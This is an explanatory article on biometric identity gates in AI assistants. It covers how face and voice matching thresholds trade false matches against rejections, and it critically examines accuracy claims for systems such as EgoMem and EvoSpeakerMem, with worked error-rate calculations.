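# Face and speaker recognition as identity gates in personal AI assistants: accuracy claims, harms of false matches, and the choice of thresholds

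## How an assistant recognises a person, and how its errors are counted

Face recognition and speaker recognition identify a person from an image of the face or a recording of the voice. Phones, banks and passport gates use them, as do some personal AI assistants, which are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks with access to someone's messages, calendar, accounts or past conversations. When several people share an assistant, it has to determine whose data a request concerns. One way to do this is an identity gate, which allows access to personal data or actions only if the software recognises the face or voice of someone who has enrolled.

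An identity gate can mistake one person for another or fail to recognise the right person. Developers trade one error for the other by adjusting a number called the threshold. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know which error it counts and who took part in the test.

### From "read my messages" to an open inbox

Apple's *Make personal content requests on HomePod* lists "Read my unread messages" among the things an owner can say to the company's home speaker. The speaker can tell up to six users of a shared home apart by voice, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, while guests can still ask for music, timers or the weather. The sequence described below is the usual one in published research systems, and Apple's implementation may differ in detail.

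The microphone captures a few seconds of speech, and a neural network turns the recording into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *EgoMem* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research assistant built to recognise its users by face and voice, with 256 numbers in each voice embedding and 512 in each face embedding. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same speaker and dissimilar ones for recordings of different speakers. When each member of the household enrolled, the assistant computed and stored an embedding of their voice, called a template.

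The software then compares the new embedding with each template and gives the pair a similarity score. This is commonly the cosine of the angle between the two, treated as vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they have nothing in common. If the best score reaches the threshold, the assistant treats the speaker as the owner of that template and opens the owner's data. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the match doesn't depend on the words of the request. The assistant searches for stored facts only in the matched user's part of the memory, and uses no personal memory for a request that matches nobody.

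The assistant grants access if a person's score exceeds a threshold, which the system owner sets "to implement a policy", as Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts it in his slides *Face Recognition* (2026). Many owners will start from a supplier's default. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* describes scores from 0 to 1 and a default threshold of 0.5. Microsoft calls this default a compromise between security and convenience, and advises customers to adjust it using their own recordings. At the default, the system would accept an impostor who scored 0.6 and reject a rightful user who scored 0.4.

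### One claimed identity, or anyone who might be in the room

In verification (1:1), the person claims an identity and the software checks the sample against that person's stored template. A phone that unlocks for its single owner works this way, since picking it up amounts to claiming to be the owner. In identification (1:N), the person makes no such claim, and the software searches all N templates for the best match. A shared smart speaker has to do this when someone says "Read my messages" without giving a name.

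Identification can be closed-set or open-set. In closed-set identification, the speaker is always one of the people enrolled, so the software can pick the highest score without a threshold. In open-set identification, the speaker may be a stranger. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the household task as open-set. The software must assign each utterance either to one of N known members or to an extra class, "none of the known speakers", which the paper calls guests. This requires very little extra computation, because open-set identification makes the same N comparisons as closed-set identification and then applies a threshold.

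Most of the difficulty lies in that last step. *VoxWatch* (2023), a benchmark for detecting whether a voice belongs to anyone on a list, omits the closed-set task because preliminary tests showed that systems could identify a speaker already known to be on the list with a precision above 99%. Homes have visitors, so a shared assistant faces the open-set problem whether or not its developers tested for it. Its identity gate also acts on the system's answer without a human check. Grother calls such searches "lights out", as distinct from searches that return a list of candidates for an investigator to review.

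### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it rejects. Both definitions go back at least to *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. The current testing standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021), keeps both terms and has a separate clause on identification tests with people who have not enrolled.

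Ten invented scores of each kind are enough to show how the two rates move.

| Comparison | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Same person (genuine) | 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 |
| Different people (impostor) | 0.72, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.17, 0.09 |

The two rows overlap, as they do in practice. A genuine speaker with a cold may score 0.47, and two people with similar voices may score 0.72. No threshold separates the rows completely, and each threshold gives its own pair of error rates.

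| Threshold | Impostors accepted (FMR) | Genuine speakers rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

At 0.60 the two rates are equal, so the equal error rate (EER) of this toy system is 20%. The EER is popular for ranking recognisers because it summarises the trade-off in one figure, but that doesn't mean a product should run at that threshold. A developer who wants to keep both impostors out of the inbox has to raise the threshold to 0.75, and then half of the genuine attempts fail. Two recognisers with the same EER can also differ widely at a strict threshold, so Mansfield and Wayman prefer a curve that plots one error rate against the other over all thresholds. Where to operate on that curve depends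 on how serious each kind of error is, and there are formal ways to weight errors accordingly.

FMR and FNMR measure errors in single comparisons, but a transaction can include several tries. Suppose a gate allows three tries, with an FMR of 1% and an FNMR of 10% per try. If the tries were independent, an impostor would get in about 3% of the time and the rightful user would fail all three only once in a thousand. Real tries are not independent, since the same cold can spoil all three, but retries still make both the rightful user and an impostor more likely to get in. Mansfield and Wayman therefore reserve the terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" for transactions, and they include failures to capture a usable sample in those rates. Other sources use the terms for either kind of count, so readers have to check which is meant.

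The impostors in these tests are also "zero-effort", meaning they present their own face or voice unaltered. A false match rate (FMR) measured this way covers accidental matches but not spoofing, where someone presents a recording or a synthetic copy.

### Why a high pass@1 carries no information about strangers

Search systems are often scored with a different figure, pass@k, which is the share of searches in which a correct entry is among the top k results. Looking at several results makes sense for documents, and Yao and colleagues use pass@5 to score how well EgoMem finds stored facts. An assistant deciding whether to open somebody's inbox uses only the top entry, so the relevant figure is pass@1, also known as rank-1 or top-1 accuracy.

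Pass@1 measures how often the right template scores highest, so when every speaker in the test has enrolled, the threshold does not affect it. But a stranger's voice also has a closest template, so the gate needs a threshold to reject strangers. Two gates built on the same recogniser, one with a threshold of 0 and the other with a threshold of 0.9, have the same pass@1, yet the first admits any stranger whose voice scores above 0 against some template, while the second admits hardly any.

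Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HyVox*, measured how well one household system identified members and how well it told members from guests. They simulated 20 households from a public collection of recorded speech, using speakers who were not in the network's training data. With two members per household, top-1 accuracy was 99.6% and the EER for telling members from guests was 5.5%. With twenty members, the figures were 94.9% and 13.2%. Telling members from guests is harder because a guest has to score below the threshold on every template in the house, while a member only needs to score higher on their own template than on the others. HyVox runs on a very small low-power chip and represents each voice with only 32 numbers, so larger models should have lower error rates, but the chip does not cause the gap between the two kinds of figure.

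When an assistant searches its enrolled speakers for a match, it can wrongly reject an enrolled speaker as a guest or mistake them for another enrolled speaker. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) counts both errors in one rate, as a share of all utterances by enrolled speakers. The second error is worse for both people, since one gets the wrong data and the other's data is disclosed.

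### The chance that a stranger matches somebody

If one comparison with a stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, then N independent comparisons all stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that the stranger matches at least one of N enrolled people is the remainder:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 1%, a visitor to a household with six enrolled people has a 5.9% chance of matching at least one of them. With 50 templates, the most that Microsoft's identification service would compare at once, the chance is 39.5%. With an FMR of 0.1%, the two figures fall to 0.6% and 4.9%. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* approximates the chance as N × FMR, where N is the number of templates. This works as long as the FMR is far smaller than 1/N, but for 50 templates at an FMR of 1% it gives 50% instead of 39.5%.

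A threshold that suits two people can thus be far too lax for a larger group. When Addy and colleagues fixed the threshold at the EER point for two members and enrolled twenty, the system admitted 32.1% of guests. Their device therefore changes its threshold with the number of people enrolled.

The formula holds only if the comparisons are independent, which can be roughly checked against the HyVox figures. A 5.5% chance of admission with two templates corresponds to an FMR of about 2.8% per comparison, for which the formula gives a 43% chance of admission with twenty templates. The measured figure was lower. This would be expected if a voice unlike one member's tends to be unlike the others' too, because each extra template would then add less to the chance of admission than the formula assumes. The speakers in each simulated household shared an accent, which might strengthen this effect,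 but averaging over households that differ from one another would also lower the figure.

Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high face scores between different people, and identical twins score much like two photographs of one person. Visitors to a home are often relatives, so a supplier who measures FMR on random pairs of people will understate the risk from the most frequent visitors, and adjusting N doesn't correct this. NIST also cautions that false match rates differ between demographic groups, so a single FMR may not be accurate for any particular household. It adds that a minority of search algorithms adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate about constant as the list grows, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

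### When a test finds no errors

In the toy example, no impostor got past a threshold of 0.75, but the table has only ten impostor trials, so the true error rate could still be high. If that rate is p, a test of n independent trials shows no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence after n trials without an error. This is called the rule of three. Three hundred trials without an error therefore support a claim that the rate is 1% or less. For ten trials the approximation is rough, and the exact limit is 26%. To support a claimed false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent impostor trials without a match.

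Independent trials are hard to obtain here too. Mansfield and Wayman call the rule over-optimistic for biometrics because people differ in how easily a system confuses them with others. Ten samples from each of a hundred people are therefore weaker evidence than one sample from each of a thousand. When an assistant is tested on thousands of queries from only a few dozen voices, the number of voices better indicates how far to trust an error-free result.

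### What an error does in an assistant

The same false match can be trivial or serious depending on what the gate opens. For a smart device that plays personalised content, Microsoft describes the consequence of a false positive as unnecessary activation and considers some of these acceptable, whereas for a banking app it recommends a higher threshold and another way in for customers whom the software rejects. The first description suits a playlist. It doesn't suit an assistant that holds messages and memories, where errors have at least these results:

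- The assistant discloses one person's data to another. When this happens because of a false match it is a wrong authorization. Nobody can take back a message that the speaker has read aloud to the wrong person, and the owner may never learn of it.
- Someone acts in another person's name. The personal requests that Apple lists for HomePod include sending messages and making phone calls, so a visitor whom the speaker mistook for a member could do either from that member's account.
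- The assistant writes facts into the wrong profile. Zhang and colleagues call this contamination, and their own system does not correct it automatically. A visitor's remark about an illness then becomes part of what the assistant "knows" about its owner and can colour later answers. If the software also updates templates from new recordings, as many household designs do, a false match can pull the owner's template towards the visitor's voice and make the next false match more likely.
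- The gate refuses the rightful user. This is the false non-match, and how much it hurts depends on whether there is another way in, such as a step-up check: a PIN, an unlocked phone or some other second proof of identity. In an assistant that enrols unknown voices by itself, the user may notice no refusal at all. The software opens a new, empty profile and splits the person's history in two, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, a later request to correct or delete that history may then reach only part of it.

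## EgoMem: an assistant that identifies users by face and voice

EgoMem is a memory system for assistants that watch and listen continuously, such as a robot in a home or a public building. Yao and colleagues, most of them at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, posted the first version of the paper in September 2025 and a revision in February 2026. The system uses a camera and microphone to identify who is present, loads what it has stored about that person, and can speak first, for example by greeting them by name. It has no login, so only the face and voice check separates one person's memory from another's.

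### From camera and microphone to a loaded profile

For each user, EgoMem stores one face embedding, one voice embedding and a profile containing a name, personal facts, preferences and summaries of earlier conversations. Every 2 seconds, a background process computes new face and voice embeddings from the latest video and audio. For faces, it uses two published models bundled in the open-source library DeepFace. RetinaFace finds the face in the image, and Facenet512 computes the embedding.

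The software then finds the stored face with the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). If that distance is below 0.3 (a similarity above 0.7), the software treats the person as that user. Otherwise it treats them as new. Yao and colleagues call the 0.3 threshold "pre-tuned" but don't describe the tuning. For the voice, they use a version of WavLM, a large speech model, adapted to tell speakers apart.

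After a match, the software writes the user's profile as text into a reserved block at the start of the dialogue model's input, where it remains for every piece of speech the model produces. The block changes only when the recognised user changes, and the model then reprocesses the whole conversation with the new profile. Yao and colleagues don't mention requiring several checks in a row to agree, so a single wrong check may be enough to swap profiles.

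A visitor who stays for ten minutes goes through 300 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of matching some user, the chance of at least one match would be 26%. The real figure would be lower because successive images of one face are far from independent, but turning their head or walking into different light gives the visitor another chance of being matched.

The match also determines whose profile EgoMem updates. The software processes the recorded stream in chunks of about 11 minutes. A small model marks where each person's conversation starts and ends, a language model extracts facts from it, and the face and voice search runs again to select the profile. If the person is already known, another language model merges the new facts with the old ones and resolves conflicts. After a false match, a visitor's remark could therefore replace a true fact about the owner.

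If the person is unknown, EgoMem creates a profile and stores their face and voice. Each new person therefore adds templates that a later stranger could falsely match. The paper describes only fixed thresholds, so a robot in a lobby would mistake strangers for stored users more and more often.

An extended version also records how users are related and can search the profiles of a user's contacts. In the paper's example, Emily asks whether any of her colleagues love tennis, and the assistant answers from a record of what John told it. Someone whom the software mistook for Emily could learn about John too. (John may not have expected Emily to hear about it either, but that is a question of design and not of recognition.)

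### Adaptive s-norm

Some voices resemble many others, and some recordings get high scores against almost everything because of the microphone or background noise, so a fixed threshold on the raw similarity score is too lenient for some speakers and too strict for others. Adaptive s-norm (symmetric score normalisation) corrects for this by measuring how unusual a score is for the two recordings involved.

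The software keeps a cohort, a collection of voices that belong to none of the users. It compares the new recording with the cohort, picks the closest cohort voices, and computes the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of their scores. It does the same for the stored template, which gives μ₂ and σ₂. In the usual form of the method, a raw score s becomes

½ × [(s − μ₁)/σ₁ + (s − μ₂)/σ₂]

The method is "adaptive" because it uses only the closest cohort voices, which are the ones most likely to cause a false match. EgoMem uses the closest 200 from a pool of 1,000 Chinese recordings for new speech, and from a pool of 2,000 for templates.

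Suppose two comparisons both have a raw similarity of 0.62. In the first, the nearest cohort voices average 0.30 against the new recording, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.35 against the template, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Subtracting each mean from 0.62 and dividing by its standard deviation gives 5.3 and 3.9, which average to a final score of 4.6. In the second, the voices are more distinctive. The means are 0.22 and 0.26, the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.06, and the final score is 7.0. EgoMem's deployed threshold is 6, so it would accept only the second pair.

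These scores are measured in standard deviations, which is why the thresholds in the paper are numbers like 4.63 and 6 instead of fractions of 1. The scores also depend on the cohort. A developer who replaced the Chinese recordings with other voices would get different scores for the same two people and would have to set the threshold again.

### When the face and the voice disagree

Yao and colleagues write that the software compares the face and voice embeddings with those of each user and loads a profile "if a valid user is found". They don't say what happens if the face and voice match different users, or if only one matches. The face search stops if the camera detects no face, and it's unclear whether the voice alone can then open a profile.

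This would soon come up in a home. For example, Emily might be sitting in front of the camera while a guest asks a question from the kitchen. The paper covers only cases with one active speaker at a time, and this is one of them because Emily is silent.

The missing rule strongly affects the error rates. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) tested freely available recognisers at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. FaceNet, from the same family as EgoMem's face model, rejected 8.6% of genuine face pairs, and the voice recogniser ECAPA-TDNN rejected 5.1% of genuine voice pairs. The table shows how a gate built from these two would perform under the two simplest rules if face and voice errors were independent.

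| Rule | Impostors accepted (FMR) | Genuine users rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice must both match | 0.0001% | 13.3% |
| Either one is enough | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The first rule admits about 2,000 times fewer impostors and locks out about 30 times more rightful users. The independence assumption makes the first rule look better than it is, since sisters often look and sound alike. Even so, nobody can work out EgoMem's error rate from its separate face and voice figures without knowing which rule it follows.

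### Four figures and their tests

Yao and colleagues summarise their retrieval and memory modules as over 95% accurate. For retrieval, this claim is based on four measurements of different things.

| Figure | What the test measured | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4% accuracy | Whether two photographs show the same person | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
| pass@1 of 95.8%, or 96.5% with s-norm | Whether the right speaker ranks first | 1,000 VoxCeleb recordings against 120 speakers |
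| EER of 0.89% | Whether two recordings are of the same speaker | 5,000 VoxCeleb samples, one genuine to 119 impostor |
| pass@5 of 96% | Whether a text search finds the right stored fact | 200 queries against 500 texts |

The last row has nothing to do with recognising people.

### The face figure

Yao and colleagues point out that the 98.4% agrees with the public result for the same model. Serengil and Özpınar (2024) obtained that public result in *A Benchmark of Facial Recognition Pipelines and Co-Usability Performances of Modules*, using Facenet512 and RetinaFace on 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. Human accuracy is 97.5% according to DeepFace's own documentation, so the model does better than people on this task.

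An accuracy of 98.4% on 1,000 pairs means 16 errors. If all 16 were false matches, the FMR would be 16 in 500 different-person pairs, or 3.2%. If all were misses, the measured FMR would be zero. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Serengil and Özpınar found that the pairs a model got wrong in every configuration were mostly pairs of the same person, often with sunglasses or a cap in one picture. But by the rule of three, even zero errors on 500 different-person pairs would only show that the FMR is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a stranger would match somebody among 120 enrolled people about half the time.

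Serengil and Özpınar chose thresholds by information gain, which measures how much a cut-off reduces uncertainty about whether a pair shows one person or two. This method doesn't account for whether a false match does more harm than a miss. A tutorial for the DeepFace library, *Deep Face Recognition with ArcFace in Keras and Python* (2020), applies it to another model using 276 pairs, of which 239 show different people. One false match among those 239 pairs is a rate of 0.4%, so a set this small can't be used to tune a threshold for rarer errors. It is unknown whether EgoMem's threshold of 0.3 was chosen in a similar way.

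*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describes a database (LFW) of 13,233 images of 5,749 people, taken from online news articles. Of these people, 4,069 appear only once. The researchers wanted natural variety in expression, age, clothing and background, and they put different people in the training and test sets so that software couldn't learn the test faces beforehand. They also list the database's biases, which include few images in very low light, few side views, and few faces seen from above or below. A small robot in a living room in the evening will see people from below and in poor light much of the time.

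The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild say on its home page that the set has very few children and a relatively small proportion of women, and that it isn't large enough to show that software has been tested thoroughly. They add that it's very difficult to extrapolate from comparing pairs of faces to searching among N people, which is what EgoMem does.

Drawing more pairs from the same photographs would not establish a very low FMR. Ahmed and Imtiaz scored two million different-person pairs from LFW, and they put the smallest FMR a test can resolve at roughly one divided by the number of such pairs, which here would be 1 in two million. But those pairs reuse the same 1,680 people, and they warn that treating the pairs as independent understates the uncertainty. If no person may appear in more than one pair, all 5,749 people in LFW yield only 2,874 pairs, and the rule of three then gives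 a limit of about 0.1%.

The pairs are also easy, because the standard test list combines different people at random and most impostors look nothing like the person they are compared with. The database contains a pair of twins, but according to the list of known errors, the test never pairs their photographs as different people. Results on LFW therefore understate the risk of a false match with a visiting relative.

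The choice of pairs also affects the genuine comparisons. Ahmed and Imtiaz measured an equal error rate (EER) of 3.9% for FaceNet on their own selection from LFW, more than twice the 1.6% error implied by an accuracy of 98.4%. They used a different face detector and possibly a different version of the model, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole gap.

### The voice figures

In the first voice test, Yao and colleagues compared 1,000 recordings from VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrities' speech taken from online videos, with one template from each of 120 speakers. They found that the right speaker came first 958 times with plain cosine similarity and 965 times with adaptive s-norm. They call the improvement moderate and say it confirms that s-norm helps, but a difference of seven recordings in a thousand is weak evidence. The paper reports only the totals, not how many errors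 s-norm corrected and how many it introduced. If it corrected seven and introduced none, the gain is probably real, but if it corrected thirty and introduced twenty-three, the gain could easily be chance.

Pass@1 is also a poor way to judge s-norm. Normalising against the new recording's cohort alone rescales all 120 scores alike and can't change their ranking, so any gain in Pass@1 has to come from the template side. The main reason to use s-norm is to let one threshold serve many voices, which Pass@1 can't measure because it uses no threshold. Comparing the EER with and without s-norm would have measured this, but Yao and colleagues give the EER only once.

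That EER is 0.89%, at a threshold of 4.63. The test set had one same-speaker pair for every 119 different-speaker pairs, "yielding 5,000 samples in total". If the samples are pairs, only about 42 of them are same-speaker pairs. Each miss then adds about 2.4 percentage points to the measured false non-match rate (FNMR), so an EER of 0.89% would have to come from interpolating or averaging between neighbouring thresholds. Even with no misses among 42 same-speaker pairs, the true FNMR could be as high as 7%.

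On a more favourable reading, each "sample" is a recording that the software compared with one matching and 119 non-matching templates. The test would then have had 5,000 genuine pairs and 595,000 impostor pairs, and 0.89% would be a reliable figure for these speakers. The wording fits the first reading better, but the researchers could clarify which is correct.

Yao and colleagues describe this second test as more challenging and point to the imbalance of 1 to 119. The imbalance doesn't make the EER harder to achieve, since FMR is computed only over impostor pairs and FNMR only over genuine pairs, but it does make an acceptance less reliable. At the EER threshold the software would accept nearly all of the 42 genuine pairs and also about 44 of the 4,958 impostor pairs, so roughly half of the pairs it accepted would be of two different people.

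With independent comparisons, an FMR of 0.89% gives a stranger these chances of matching at least one template:

| Enrolled people | Chance that a stranger matches somebody |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 120 | 66% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The paper reports only the speed of searches among more than 1,000 entries, which take less than a tenth of a second. To keep a stranger's chance of being falsely matched at 1% with 120 people enrolled, the FMR would have to be about 1 in 12,000. Showing that would take about 36,000 independent impostor trials without a match.

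A stricter threshold would lower EgoMem's FMR but reject more genuine users, and the paper doesn't report how many. The ECAPA-TDNN recogniser in Ahmed and Imtiaz's test gives a rough estimate, because its EER on VoxCeleb was 0.9%, almost the same as EgoMem's. At an FMR of 0.1%, it rejected 5.1% of genuine pairs, and a stranger compared with 120 templates would still have an 11% chance of a match. EgoMem might do better or worse at such a threshold. Ahmed and Imtiaz's voice figures are also limited, because their million impostor pairs came from only 40 speakers, who form 780 different pairs of people.

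### The deployed threshold

Yao and colleagues raised EgoMem's threshold from 4.63 to 6 for deployment, based on "human case studies", to balance precision (the share of acceptances that are right) and recall (the share of genuine users accepted). Raising it makes sense if about half of the acceptances in their test set were wrong. But they don't say how many cases they looked at or who took part, and they give neither an FMR nor an FNMR at 6. The published EER therefore describes a setting that the deployed system doesn't use. At 6, the FMR should be lower than 0.89% and the FNMR higher, but the sizes of these differences are unknown.

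The other tests in the EgoMem paper don't fill this gap. In one, people compared the assistant with another in live conversation, but the test left memory out and used everyday questions that didn't depend on it. Another test compared two ways of splitting a recording into conversations, using 30 recorded streams with several speakers each. Human judges preferred the memories from the trained model in 14 streams and those from a rule-based method in 6, with 10 ties. The paper doesn't report how often either method credited a conversation to the wrong person.

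### A disclosure scored as a wrong answer

To test the whole assistant, Yao and colleagues had a language model mark each answer 1 if it was personalised and consistent with the user's profile, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.959 for the basic version on clean audio and 0.876 for the extended version with background noise. The researchers later examined 50 bad answers and attributed 68% to misunderstanding the user, 22% to the text search and 10% to poor use of the retrieved facts. The software received the correct user's profile from the start of these tests, so neither the scores nor the error analysis includes cases of mistaken identity.

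In an appendix, they suggest correcting for this by multiplying the scores by 0.96 to 0.98, reasoning that an answer scores zero if identification fails. The range presumably reflects the voice and face results. The correction lowers the score for the extended version with noise from 0.876 to between 0.84 and 0.86.

This is reasonable arithmetic for average answer quality, but it hides the error that matters most in an identity gate, which is a false match. Two assistants might each fail to identify the user in 30 of 1,000 requests. The first finds no match in those cases and answers without personal information. The second opens another person's profile each time and reads from it. Both get a factor of 0.97, so telling a visitor about the owner's illness lowers the score by exactly as much as forgetting the user's favourite sport.

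The calculation leaves out strangers, so the factor measures only how often the software recognises people it has on record, not how often it opens a profile for a stranger.

Yao and colleagues present EgoMem as a baseline for future research and never claim that it prevents unauthorized access. They mainly asked whether a speaking assistant can find and use a remembered profile in real time, and an average answer score is a sensible way to study that. They trained on invented users, so their experiments put nobody's secrets at risk. The objections above apply to anyone who reads the figures as evidence of security or copies the thresholds into a product for homes and public spaces, where Yao and colleagues envision such assistants being used. A developer of such a product would need to count wrong authorizations directly, as some other research groups have done, and decide how much worse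 they are than rejections before choosing a threshold.

### A robot that also uses names, and a two-step check

*Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (Kang, Voloshynovskiy and Magnenat Thalmann, 2026) describes SUMMER, a memory system that makes more use of what the person says. SUMMER checks both a name and a face, and it uses its memory only after the user has volunteered a name. It scores how closely the spelling of that name matches a stored one, accepts scores above 0.8, and asks a clarifying question between 0.6 and 0.8. "Christina" and "Christine" score about 0.89, so it would treat them as the same name.

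The robot then compares faces with a threshold of 0.5. This can't be compared with EgoMem's 0.3, because the two systems use different face models and Kang and colleagues don't specify whether 0.5 is a similarity or a distance. The name could still make the gate safer if the robot compares the face only with the template stored under that name. A stranger would then be compared with one template instead of N, although anyone who knows the owner's name could choose the owner's template. Kang and colleagues tested which scenes the robot remembers, how well it retrieves them and how fast it replies, but not how often it identifies the right person.

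*Two-step Authentication* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does specify how face and voice work together. The system first picks a person by face and then checks the voice against that person alone. The face model is a classifier trained on 924 images of five people, including altered copies of the original photographs, and its accuracy is 95.1%. The paper describes no class for strangers, so the classifier apparently identifies anyone in front of the camera as one of the five, leaving only the voice check to keep strangers out.

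The voice model reached an EER of 3.5% on recordings of 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Chen and colleagues also report 98.9% accuracy and 86.5% recall, so the model rejected 13.5% of genuine samples. They don't give a combined error rate for the two steps. If the steps fail independently, a rightful user would pass both about 82% of the time. The software would compare a stranger's voice with one user's voice instead of all five. At the EER threshold, the stranger would have a 3.5% chance of getting in, compared with about 16% if the software searched all five.

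## Tests of assistants that unlock memory by voice or face

The tests of EgoMem didn't measure how often the assistant opened one person's memory to somebody else. Zhang and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and the delivery company Meituan, measured this for their voice-only memory system, EvoSpeakerMem, which they described in October 2026. They report wrong authorizations alongside correct answers, so readers can work out the trade-off between the two at a given setting.

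### Linking a voice to a profile

EvoSpeakerMem has no enrolment step. For each turn (one person's uninterrupted stretch of speech), it computes an embedding with the voice recogniser ECAPA-TDNN and compares it with the template of every existing profile. If the highest similarity is 0.489 or more, it links the turn to the best-matching profile. Otherwise it creates a new profile, as EgoMem does. It stores facts from the turn in the matched or new profile. When someone asks a personal question, it opens the best-matching profile if the similarity reaches the same threshold.

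Linking a person to the wrong profile causes the contamination described earlier, and creating an unnecessary new profile splits that person's history, which Zhang and colleagues call fragmentation. Both faults stay in the assistant's memory after the conversation ends. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of speech-based assistants, lists contamination among the faults that may appear only over repeated encounters, so a test of single comparisons is likely to miss it.

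Voices and recording conditions change, so a template may need updating. Zhang and colleagues compared four policies:

- Fixed: the software keeps the first embedding for good.
- Update: it averages every linked turn into the template.
- Gated update: it averages in only those turns that score at least 0.58.
- All samples: it keeps every embedding and scores a new turn by its average similarity to the closest few.

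With averaging, the second turn in a profile makes up half of the template, while the hundredth makes up only 1%. If that second turn comes from another person, the template is halfway between two voices and may match both. The stricter threshold of 0.58 for updating the template guards against this. A turn that scores 0.52 still adds facts to the profile but does not change the template.

### Correct answers and wrong authorizations

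For their main test, LoCoMo-ID, Zhang and colleagues adapted ten long written conversations, each between two people, with accompanying questions about what each person had said. They rewrote questions such as "What did Caroline research?" as "What did I research?", so that the right answer depends on who asks. They then converted everything to synthetic speech, using three pairs of voices for each conversation. This gave 30 simulated two-person households with 17,646 turns and 4,113 first-person questions. In a second, "shifted" condition, they added simulated room echo, microphone effects and noise to the conversations but left the questions clean.

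For each question, the assistant opens the right person's memory, the wrong person's, or none. An answer counts as correct only if it comes from the right person's memory.

| Condition | Policy | Right memory | Wrong memory | Denied | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fixed | 4,084 | 0 | 29 | 71.41% |
| Clean | Update | 3,993 | 115 | 5 | 73.43% |
| Clean | Gated update | 4,110 | 0 | 3 | 75.27% |
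| Clean | All samples | 3,993 | 116 | 4 | 73.64% |
| Shifted | Fixed | 4,079 | 1 | 33 | 60.15% |
| Shifted | Update | 3,993 | 115 | 5 | 70.24% |
| Shifted | Gated update | 4,109 | 0 | 4 | 71.77% |
| Shifted | All samples | 3,993 | 116 | 4 | 72.40% |

On clean speech, gated updating gave the most correct answers and no wrong authorizations, so there was no tradeoff between the two. In the shifted condition, keeping all samples gave slightly more correct answers, so a developer who compared only correct answers would choose it.

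The difference of 0.63 percentage points is about 26 correct answers out of 4,113. To get them, the system opened the wrong person's memory 116 times. If a correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong authorization does harm c, the change is worthwhile only if 26 is more than 116 × c, so c must be below about 0.22. A developer would have to consider opening someone's memory to another person less than a quarter as bad as failing to answer one question. That might be defensible for music preferences, but it's hard to defend for messages or medical facts.

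Zhang and colleagues count a wrong authorization even if the language model then declines to answer or answers incorrectly, so not every wrong authorization reveals something. But even if only one in five did, the break-even point would still be where a disclosure is only about 1.1 times as bad as a missed answer.

The 26 answers probably come from reduced fragmentation. In the shifted condition, the 60 simulated people ended up with 410 profiles under the fixed policy, 224 under gated updating and 154 when the system kept all samples. Each question opens only one profile, so the assistant can't use facts stored in a person's other profiles. When Zhang and colleagues let the assistant search everyone's memory without an identity gate, the fixed policy's score rose from 60.15% to 69.27%. They treat fragmentation as only a possible explanation, because the two scores also use different rules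 for what counts as correct. If fragmentation is the cause, a developer could look for a safer way to rejoin a person's profiles instead of accepting the disclosures.

### One or two confusable pairs

The number of wrong authorizations hardly changes between clean and shifted speech, which would be odd if the errors were unrelated. They may stem from mistakes made when people first spoke. In each condition, the software linked two of the 60 people to their partner's profile at that point instead of creating a new one. The update policy could then blend the two voices into one template, so many of the second person's questions would open the first person's memory. An average person in the test asks 69 questions, so two such people could account for all 115 errors.

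The results for different update thresholds on clean speech fit this explanation.

| Update threshold | Wrong authorizations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 115 | 73.33% |
| 0.54 | 32 | 74.81% |
| 0.58 | 0 | 75.27% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 75.27% |
| 0.66 | 0 | 75.47% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 75.44% |

The count falls in two steps, as it would if the stricter thresholds separated first one pair of voices and then the other. If so, an average rate of 2.8% wrong authorizations is misleading, because most households would have no problem, while in one or two, someone would regularly get access to their partner's memory.

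The absence of wrong authorizations with gated updating is also weaker evidence than a test of 4,113 questions would normally provide. If the system's mistakes depend on which two voices are paired, the test has only 30 independent trials, and by the rule of three up to about 10% of pairs could still be confusable. Zhang and colleagues chose the 0.58 threshold partly because it gave no wrong authorizations on these same clean questions. The shifted condition is a better check, although it uses the same voices.

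### The threshold that opens the memory

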